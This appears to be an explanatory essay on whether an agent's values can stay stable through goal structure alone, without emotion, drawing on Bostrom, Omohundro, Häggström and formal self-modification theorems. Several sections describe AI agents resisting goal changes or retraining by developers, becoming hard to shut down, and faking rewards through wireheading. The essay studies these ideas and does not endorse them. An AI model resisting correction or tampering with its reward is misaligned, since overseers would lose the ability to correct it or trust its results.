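# Can goal structure alone keep an agent's values stable, without emotion?

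## What does it mean to have stable values without emotion?

An agent has stable values if what it ultimately cares about stays the same over time, under pressure, as it learns, and when it has chances to change itself. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, whether a person, a company or a computer program. People usually explain stable values at least partly by emotion. For example, a father keeps looking after his child because he loves her. One school of thought in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) holds instead that an agent's values remain stable because of the way its goals fit together, and that an agent with no emotions could keep the same values for as long as it existed.

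The claim that goal structure alone can keep an agent's values stable without emotion is far more plausible on some meanings of "values", "stable" and "emotion" than on others.

### Goals, utility functions and affect

Suppose Marta wants the river in her town to be clean, and would want this even if nobody swam there or thanked her. A clean river is one of her final goals, which are things an agent pursues for their own sake. Marta also sits on a council committee, raises money for testing kits and gets up early to collect water samples. These are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help the river. If she learned that the committee had no power over the factory upstream, she would leave it, and nobody would say that her values had changed.

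In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) likewise expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. He also distinguishes a change in final goals from a change in beliefs about them. If Marta discovered that she had cared about the herons all along and only thought she cared about the water, her beliefs about her values would change, but her values would not.

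A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that an observer can describe an agent as choosing the option with the highest expected number. Suppose Marta's utility function assigns 10 to a clean river, 4 to a half-clean one and 0 to a filthy one. She can sue the factory, with an even chance of a clean or a filthy river, or accept a settlement that is certain to leave the river half clean. Suing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the settlement has an expected utility of 4. An agent with this function would therefore sue, and the calculation includes no term for how Marta feels.

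Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls such a function prescriptive when programmers write it into a machine, which then computes with it, and descriptive when it merely formalises preferences the agent already has. Marta's numbers are descriptive at best, and Armstrong counts both humans and neural networks among the agents that do not run on a utility function. A function inside a program might help determine what the program does later, but a description of Marta's preferences cannot keep them stable, since it goes out of date as soon as they change.

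Affect covers emotion, mood and how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels. When Marta sees foam pouring from the factory's pipe and becomes angry, she judges the discharge to be an outrage, her heart speeds up, she feels bad, her face hardens, she wants to march to the gate and she can think of little else. These reactions match the components of an emotional episode listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018). Theorists disagree about which components are essential. Some define emotions as feelings, others as evaluations or motives, and each definition has counterexamples.

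### Four ways for a value to be stable

Marta's concern for the river could be stable in any of these ways:

- She does not choose to change it. The concern costs her sleep and money, a hypnotist offers to rid her of it, and she declines.
- Outside influence does not change it. She takes a job at the factory and still cares after ten years among colleagues who shrug at the discharges. For an AI system, the most important influence of this kind is further training.
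- Pressure and temptation do not override it in action. The factory's manager offers her money to lose a sample, and she sends it to the laboratory anyway.
- It survives new knowledge and reflection. She learns that the river was a marsh until engineers dug a channel through it, thinks hard about why she cares, and goes on caring.

Each of these needs its own argument. Marta may be certain to turn the hypnotist away and still lose her concern at the factory, because nobody there ever asks her to decide anything. A proof that a rational agent would refuse to give up its goals would cover only the changes that the agent gets to choose. Temptation can change what Marta does without changing what she values. If she pockets the manager's money, she may care about the river as much as before and be ashamed of herself. A person can also keep a value for decades by taking care never to think about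 it, which is stability of a sort but gives little evidence of what would happen if they did think about it.

People are unreliable in all four ways, and sometimes they change their final goals on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of a person who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

### Felt emotion and functional emotion

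Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree on whether an emotion has to be felt. In *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, the psychologist Andrew Ortony (2025) makes conscious experience one of five necessary conditions. An emotion must also be about something, matter to the person who has it, be positive or negative, and be impossible to suppress. He treats affect as a broader category that includes vague good or bad states, which are often inaccessible to consciousness. He does not count wants as emotions, because an emotion is always a way of feeling good or bad and a want need not be.

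The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states, which are identified by their causes and effects, and sets aside whether they are felt. In Adolphs's account, emotions control behaviour at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. A mouse that sees a hawk's shadow growing larger will freeze or run depending on how near its hiding place is, and a researcher can study the state behind this behaviour without knowing whether the mouse feels afraid. Adolphs adds that this approach does not imply that animals feel nothing.

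The same approach works for machines. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found patterns of activity inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern on the words naming an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. They call the general phenomenon "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience.

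Ortony presents his definition as a proposal about how scientists should use the word, and as such it is mostly unobjectionable. But it would make the claim about goal structure too easy to defend. If only felt states count as emotions, any machine without consciousness has its values "without emotion", even one whose values would collapse without internal signals that function like fear or anger. A harder question is whether values can stay stable without those signals too. We can call them "affect-like regulation", meaning internal signals that set priorities and interrupt plans as emotions do, whether or not the system feels anything.

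"Without emotion" is ambiguous in a second way. It could mean that emotion is not necessary for stable values, so some possible agent could keep its values without it. A single convincing example would prove this. It could also mean that emotion is irrelevant, which is a much stronger claim. In that case, agents with a given goal structure would be equally likely to keep their values with or without emotion. The first claim does not imply the second, just as a person can keep appointments without a diary even if diaries make a difference to the people who use them. Emotion can also be relevant without being helpful. Marta's anger may keep her going through a dull winter of sampling, and her fear of losing her job may wear away her concern. Either effect would show that emotion is relevant to her, but not that every possible agent needs it.

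### The orthogonality thesis and the word "drive"

Much of the thinking about emotionless agents starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever. We might expect evolution to give living creatures motives related to food, injury, offspring and group loyalty, but Bostrom sees no reason why an artificial mind should care about any of these for their own sake.

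Bostrom separates his orthogonality thesis from the question of which desires are reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains but is wholly indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

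The thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong says, and he defends a narrower form of it. An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to consult its goal each time will never act intelligently. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with any of the remaining goals can exist, and says he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

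The orthogonality thesis does not directly support the idea that goals last. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips on Monday and to compute digits of pi on Wednesday would fit the thesis on both days. The thesis does remove an obstacle to stable values, because it denies that high intelligence forces the same values on every agent. If high intelligence did force them, an agent that became more intelligent would have to lose any other values it started with.

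Bostrom's clearest remark on feeling is in a footnote about the word "drive". Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued that advanced AI systems would probably share certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom agrees that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. But he rejects the word "drive" because it suggests that such goals work on a machine as psychological drives work on people, through a "phenomenological tug" that willpower may occasionally resist. He points out that filling in a tax return is a widely shared instrumental goal, yet nobody would normally speak of a drive to do it.

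The tax return is a good example, and so are Marta's grant applications, which she fills in because she sees what they are for. But the remark is about instrumental goals, and it does not explain what makes an agent stick to a final goal. Nor does it rule out that signals the agent does not feel play a part. It also describes an agent that is hardly ever tempted, because it feels no pull away from its goals. Evidence is needed to tell whether any actual system is like that.

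### Does every motive need a feeling?

One source of the suspicion that values are impossible without emotion is David Hume's eighteenth-century *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. If he wanted nothing, the total would not matter to him. Likewise, a report that the lead in the river has doubled moves Marta only because she already cares.

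Bostrom notes that Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves would support orthogonality, since learning alone would then never produce a motive. He adds that the thesis does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs did motivate, an agent with strong enough standing desires could still pursue any course of action.

Whether an agent without emotion could have what Hume calls "passion", and so have values to keep stable, depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On this theory, the pleasant thoughts and restlessness that often go with wanting are not essential. A machine with the right dispositions would have desires in this sense and would meet Hume's requirement without feeling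 anything. A rival theory identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on his 2025 book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure is part of desire. On his account, when Marta imagines the river running clear, valuation networks in her brain respond with some pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the clean river. Her desire is this pleasurable representation. Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that sugar or fat has arrived, so a desire need not be felt. He also distinguishes desires from goal states, so even if he is right about human desire, there might still be agents that have goals but no affect.

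Hume thought that people barely feel some of their motives. He called these motives calm passions, and they include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. They are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. Calm passions can still be strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions*. Hume called steadiness under temptation "strength of mind", by which he meant that the calm passions prevail over the violent ones.

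Critics have wondered whether Hume's calm passions are just a convenient invention. Qu, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, describes a student who stays in to revise while longing to go to a party. She feels that reason has won, and Hume has to reply that a passion too quiet to notice made her stay. Some interpreters defend Hume by defining a passion as whatever sets the ends of action. Qu objects that this makes the theory trivially true, because a rationalist could accept the definition and add that reason is a passion. The same objection applies to anyone who uses Hume to prove that a machine with goals must have emotions. If "passion" means only the state that sets the goal, the machine has one by definition, but this doesn't help answer the question about emotion.

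A stable value can fairly be described as a calm passion that has become what Hume calls "a settled principle of action," and it is hard to say whether such a passion belongs with the emotions or with the goals. Those who think that goals alone can keep values stable need to explain what keeps the goals settled, and they have offered three accounts. In the first, the agent has a fixed utility function and uses it to judge every option, including the option of rewriting itself. The second relies on reflective consistency, which values have if an agent would keep them after examining them, even if it could rewrite them. The third, goal protection, holds that an agent that gives up a final goal becomes less likely to achieve it, and so has a reason to prevent the change, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

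## Why would an agent protect the goals it already has?

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and he knows what the pill does. He predicts that he will commit murders if he takes it, judges that outcome to be bad, and refuses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised this case. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, applies the same reasoning to a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If someone offers to rewrite its program so that it no longer wants paperclips, the machine predicts that there will be fewer paperclips, and it declines.

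The general argument is Omohundro's. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and Bostrom later restated the point as goal-content integrity. It has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It chooses the option that it expects to achieve this goal best, judging by the goal it has when it makes the choice.
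3. It understands that its goals will determine what it does later.
4. With a different goal, it would later do less for the present one.

An agent that cares about the future has a reason to refuse a change of goal and to stop others from imposing one. A machine that cared only about the next second would have no such reason, because it would not care what it did later.

The argument that an agent will protect its goals depends mainly on the premise that it judges by its present goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains why this premise is plausible. He describes a paperclip maximiser considering a switch to ecosystem preservation, which needs some criterion for comparing the two goals. Because it has not switched yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips, and by that criterion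 making paperclips nearly always wins. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument mathematically and found that it fails for agents that evaluate the future in other ways. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

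None of the four premises refers to emotion. Gandhi would presumably be horrified by the pill, and imagining his horror may make the case more convincing to readers, but the paperclip machine reaches the same decision by prediction and comparison alone. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined designers making a system nauseous at the thought of changing its own code, to stop it from improving itself. He expected the system to treat the nausea as an obstacle and get round it, perhaps by building a second agent to do the computations it could not bring itself to do. In his example the nausea works against the system's goals. If a change threatened those goals, revulsion and calculation would both favour refusing it, and on this argument the calculation would be enough.

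The argument applies only to an agent that can evaluate outcomes by its goals and act on the result. If Carruthers is right that human desires are partly made of pleasure, then in people this evaluation already involves affect. The argument supports the claim that an agent with some means of evaluating outcomes needs no additional emotional attachment to its goals to defend them.

### When the goal itself recommends a change

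A machine that expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 10 if its engineers give it a different one, will keep its goal. But suppose the engineers will dismantle it with probability 0.995 if it resists, and a dismantled machine makes no paperclips. Keeping the goal then yields an expected 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 paperclips, while accepting the change still yields 10. If only paperclips count, the machine should let the engineers change its goal.

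More generally, let K be the number of paperclips the machine expects if it keeps its goal and survives, C the number if it accepts the change, and p the probability that resistance ends in its destruction. It should resist only if (1 − p) × K is greater than C. With the numbers above, it should give in only if p is above 99%. If the engineers instead offer a compromise goal that still gives paperclips some weight, and C rises to 400, the machine should give in whenever p is above 60%.

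Omohundro's standard example of an agent that protects its goals is a chess-playing robot. It would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that agents would sometimes accept changes to their goals. A very poor system might take payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system defeated in war would rather accept a change that kept some of its original goals than be completely destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

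In Häggström's version, a more powerful AI devoted to ecosystems can read the paperclip maximiser's source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip that the stronger AI comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, in Sweden. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the ultimatum seems not to work under functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that some of its supporters favour partly because it would protect an agent against blackmail.

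An agent protects its goal only when doing so serves the goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow considers how likely this is if we know nothing about what the agent wants. He represents each possible set of desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, spreads probabilities over these functions, and asks which choices they tend to favour. He finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom conjectured, but none towards acquiring resources or self-preservation. The bias means only that the agent is more likely to preserve its desires than it would be if it chose at random, which is much weaker than the claim that nearly every intelligent agent will guard its goals.

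Gallow also gives a counterexample. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button switches the desire back. If the agent insisted on keeping its original desire, it could never press the left button.

### Four exceptions and a blackmailer

Bostrom lists four factors that could lead an agent to change its final goals deliberately:

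- **Social signalling.** Other agents may be able to see what an agent's goals are and refuse to deal with it if they don't trust it. It might therefore adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let them check that it has.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may change them to please those others or to frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion.
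- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up more memory or processing than it is worth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof, it could delete the half it no longer needs.

Omohundro also listed situations in which an agent would benefit from changing its goals, but regarded them as rare and artificial. Miller and colleagues think there are a vast number of them. They argue that a machine may have to change its goal, and not just its behaviour, to produce more paperclips, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. A villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, for example, will not be satisfied by good behaviour alone. An agent can therefore benefit from changing its goal when it cares how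 others will treat it and they can at least partly observe the goal.

In Miller and colleagues' blackmail case, an AI that cares only about paperclips will give up, say, 100 of them to anyone who credibly threatens to destroy 1,000. Blackmailers who know this have good reason to threaten it. So the AI rewrites its utility function to make giving in to blackmail worse than losing the 1,000 paperclips, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. They leave it alone, and it ends up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original function. But if somebody carries out a threat anyway, it loses 1,000 paperclips where it would once have lost 100. The AI would also need a workable definition of blackmail, which Miller and colleagues admit is hard to write. The definition would have to exclude ordinary sales, such as a barista withholding a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

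How far Miller and colleagues disagree with Omohundro depends on how many rivals an agent has and how powerful they are. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to alter its goals. They think an AI with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. Among many equally matched rivals, all close to the edge of survival, it might give up nearly its whole original utility function for one better suited to winning allies. An AI that people can still switch off is not in the safest of these positions, and the story that opens their paper begins with such an AI.

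A series of sensible changes can also end up reversing the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a third AI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and surrender would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. Under their shared function, war is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 and surrender is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 300 = 150, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although at each step it chose the option that scored highest on the utility function it had at the time.

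Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could have made itself averse, when it joined the alliance, to any later change that was worse by its original standard. This safeguard would have blocked the surrender, but the machine would still have come to care about thumbtacks. Its original goal would have survived only as half of a new one and as a veto on further changes.

### Conversion and parenthood

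People knowingly make choices that may change what they care about, which is an obvious problem for the argument. They emigrate, join religious orders and go to university, and the person in Bostrom's example chooses to have a child while expecting to acquire a new final goal. Bostrom replies that people often let their goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He adds that the prospective parent may already want, for its own sake, to become someone who cares about another person for that person's sake, or may want certain experiences and a place in society that require the change. He also says that people have conflicting goals and may alter some of them to reduce the conflict.

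Häggström likewise attributes human flexibility to confusion. We lack clear insight into our final goals, if we have any, so we try out one after another until something fits, and other people can easily influence us. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would know exactly what it wanted. The closest human equivalent he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose.

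Bostrom's reply is convincing when there is evidence of the higher goal before the change. A woman who has hoped for years to become a devoted mother does not abandon her values when she becomes one. But a defender of the argument can always propose a higher goal afterwards. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. That may be so, but if every willing change of goal is evidence of a deeper, unchanged goal, no observation could count against the argument. Nor would the argument help predict whether a given machine will keep making paperclips.

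Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that there is no sharp line between working out what one's final goals are and finding the means to a vague final goal. His example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who seems to change his fundamental values for the better when he comes to value company above money. We could say that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it, but Petersen replies that a goal as vague as happiness explains very little.

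Scrooge also did not ask the ghosts to visit him, so his conversion is compatible with an argument about what agents choose.

### What the argument leaves open

Marta's concern for the river could be stable in four ways, and the argument best supports the one in which she turns down the hypnotist's offer. It also gives an agent a reason to resist outside influence. Omohundro expects systems to keep redundant copies of their data, check them for errors, secure themselves against intruders and guard against manipulation. But these defences help only against changes that the agent can recognise and prevent, and Marta might not notice a gradual loss of concern at the factory. Similarly, an AI system may have a strong reason to object to retraining but be unable to do so because its developers retrain it while it is switched off. Arbital also distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having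 the skill to keep them, since an agent that changes itself may not understand its own program well enough to tell which changes would alter its goals.

The argument assumes that agents act on their goals, so it does not explain what would stop Marta from betraying hers when she is tempted. Häggström dismisses the idea that a superintelligent AI might revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. By that definition, a machine cannot betray its goals by taking the factory manager's bribe, the way Marta can.

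New knowledge can also raise questions that an agent's goal doesn't settle, even for the paperclip maximiser. Petersen asks whether staples count as paperclips, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip if it can never clip paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips. A machine might have to answer such questions long after its designers wrote down the goal. Bostrom notes that an agent whose understanding of the world changes may need to translate its goal into new terms. Its present goal gives it a reason to translate faithfully, but if that goal doesn't specify whether staples count, the machine can't use it to work out which translation is faithful.

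## When does a utility function stay fixed in an agent that can rewrite itself?

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument for goal protection by describing an agent that can change its utility function every time it acts. At each step, the agent performs an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors or input channels deliver. Each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as moving a knight in chess, with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current utility function by choosing it again.

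In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into an action. The two versions are nearly equivalent because a new utility function leads to a new policy, and any policy is best under some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy and zero to departing from it.

The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a score by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, an agent that scores 1 at every step gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible.

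The agent can make any change to itself at any step, which is more freedom than a real machine would have. Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such. The designers could have penalized it for rewriting itself, much as Omohundro imagined designers making a system nauseous at the thought. But a penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as speeding up its program, and Everitt and colleagues proved that one kind of agent does not need the penalty.

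### Three ways to score the future

An agent that is deciding whether to rewrite itself has to score the futures that could follow. Let h<sub>k</sub> be everything that has happened up to step k, and u<sub>k</sub> the utility function the agent has at step k. At step t, the three agents in the model calculate these totals, adding up over every step k from t onwards:

- The hedonistic agent calculates E<sub>present</sub>[Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> u<sub>k+1</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>)]. It scores each future step by the utility function it will have chosen by then.
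- The ignorant agent calculates E<sub>present</sub>[Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>)]. It scores every future step by the utility function it has now, but does not foresee that a change to itself will affect how it acts.
- The realistic agent calculates E<sub>actual</sub>[Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>)]. It scores every future step by the utility function it has now, and it does foresee the effect on how it acts.

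E<sub>present</sub> is the expected total if the agent's present policy chooses all its future actions. E<sub>actual</sub> is the expected total if each action comes from the policy the agent will have when it takes that action.

Everitt and colleagues call this agent "hedonistic" because it aims for situations that it will score highly once it is in them. The label is technical and does not imply feeling, since a spreadsheet could do the same calculation.

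### A chess player that could award itself full marks

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit commands, one of which sets its utility function to a constant 1. Every outcome, including a loss, then has the maximum utility.

For example, suppose that each step is a whole game, worth 1 if the agent wins and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. With its current utility function, the agent wins with probability 0.6. If it rewrote that function, it would no longer have any reason to prefer good moves, and from the next game onwards it would win with probability 0.1.

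| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Leaves itself alone |

The hedonistic agent expects the maximum score for every game, because it scores future games with the constant function. The ignorant agent still scores games by wins but assumes that it will play as well as before. Only the realistic agent both scores games by wins and expects to lose most of them.

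### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice to any original goal. An agent whose utility function always returns 1 gets a total of 1 / (1 − γ), the most any plan can achieve, so switching to that function is an optimal plan. Foresight would not prevent the switch, because a hedonistic agent that knew it was about to become a terrible chess player would still expect a total of 10 from scoring its games as perfect. After the switch, it might care only about surviving to keep getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being shut down.

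According to Theorem 15, two plans that differ only in a self-modification have the same value to an ignorant agent. The agent predicts the same future actions either way, so whether it keeps its goals depends on how it breaks ties. It can also modify itself by accident, which in this framework includes a Mars rover driving into a rock and breaking its own computer. Designers could easily build an ignorant agent unintentionally, by giving it a model of the world in which its actions never affect the agent itself.

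Theorem 16 is the positive result. If a realistic agent starts with a policy π<sub>1</sub> that is optimal by its original utility function u<sub>1</sub>, then every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are as good by u<sub>1</sub> as those π<sub>1</sub> would choose. Formally, Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>t</sub>(h)) = Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>1</sub>(h)) at every later step t, where h is the history so far, π<sub>t</sub> is the agent's policy at step t, and Q<sub>1</sub> is the total utility, measured by u<sub>1</sub>, that the agent can expect after an action.

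The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some percept, as measured by u<sub>1</sub>. Because the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, adopting that policy would lower its expected total utility. The agent would do better by making the same move in the world and keeping π<sub>1</sub>. Since it always picks the option with the highest expected total, it will not adopt the worse policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

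This theorem is a good reason to think that one kind of stability does not require emotion. The realistic agent consists of a utility function, beliefs, a discount factor and a rule for picking the best option, and these are enough to make it reject every change that is harmful by the standard of its original goal. But the agent is idealized and never miscalculates, so the theorem shows only that this stability is possible in principle, and an engineer might not be able to build such an agent.

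The theorem rules out only changes that make the agent's actions worse by its original standard, so the utility function itself can still change. The chess agent could switch to a function that gives half a point for a win and nothing otherwise, because it would still play the same moves.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved the weaker result that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement never changes itself. If some other policy were strictly better, the agent would at some point be choosing a worse option than it could have, but by definition it always chooses the best. Hibbard's result establishes that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, while Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. This matters because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents.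 An ignorant chess player with a rule against pointless changes would keep its utility function only because of the rule, since it would see nothing wrong with changing it.

Hibbard adds that such an agent can still learn about the world. It uses past events to improve its predictions, but judges a change of goal by the consequences it expects.

### When the assumptions fail

Theorem 16 holds whatever the opponent does, but it doesn't cover positions that the agent's own choices rule out. If the agent never opens with a particular pawn move, it could adopt a policy that plays absurdly after that move without losing anything. If an interface fault played the move anyway, the theorem would guarantee nothing about what the agent did next.

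The agent also has to know what its changes will do, as Gandhi knows what the pill does. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard observes that a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Likewise, an agent that judges rewrites by its present goal may still accept a harmful one if it mistakes it for a harmless one.

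The theorem also doesn't cover changes that somebody else makes to the agent. In the example of Marta and her river, it covers the hypnotist's offer but not the ten years at the factory.

Everitt examined the remaining assumptions more closely with other colleagues in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). There, an agent that judges by its current reward function and foresees changes in its behaviour will have no reason to alter the function, only to preserve it, if three conditions hold:

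- The reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This fails if other agents can read it and will cooperate only with agents whose goals they like.
- The reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. This fails if the agent could learn something useful by changing its goal and watching how its user reacts.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has. An agent that wants to be the kind of agent that acts from compassion does not meet this condition.

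In several of the exceptions described by Bostrom and by Miller and colleagues, one of these conditions does not hold. For example, a paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself to deter blackmailers does not have a private utility function. So the exceptions are compatible with the theorem.

A more serious problem is that real agents make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced the perfect optimiser with one whose plan falls short of the best possible total by at most a small amount ε. They proved that by step t, self-modification can cost such an agent as much as

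min(ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have obtained from then on. The loss can grow this large because the agent discounts the future. Valued from step 1, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts as only 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or slightly less than 0.01. A rewrite that will eventually ruin the agent can therefore look like a negligible error when the agent makes it. Setting ε to 0 gives Theorem 16 again.

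Mistakes about facts or values do not build up in this way. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. This limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, whether or not the agent can rewrite itself. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its slightly mistaken standard and has no reason to adopt a worse one.

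Tětek and colleagues analysed the worst case and do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this. They also assumed that nobody corrects the agent. Still, their result removes the guarantee for any agent that is only nearly rational, and every real agent is at best nearly rational. Keeping such an agent's values stable for a long time requires something more than a well-organised goal, such as a way to detect and undo bad changes.

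An agent can also keep its utility function but lose the ability to learn what serves it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a learner that fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever this raises its immediate utility. Without a limit on complexity, the learner may end up with curves that fit its past data very well but predict new data badly. They proved that a standard guarantee of learning holds if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything the agent might turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and stays under a cap on complexity. Unlike the realistic agent, their learner looks only at immediate utility, so this is a danger for shortsighted agents in particular.

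### Cheating without changing the goal

Suppose Marta's goal were a clean reading on her testing kit rather than a clean river. She could get that reading by dipping the kit in tap water, without changing her goal.

The chess agent can do something similar. Its original utility function is the reward it has just received. If it can alter the chess program to report a win after every game, it expects a total of 10, against 6 for honest play. It calculates both totals with the utility function it already has, so the realistic agent that refused to rewrite its goal has a reason to fake its wins. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule this out.

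Researchers often call this kind of cheating wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes a short proof of when it earns more reward than honest work. If faking always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1, then each step of honest work earns at least 1 − r less than faking. With r at 0.6, the chess agent earns 0.4 less for every game it plays honestly.

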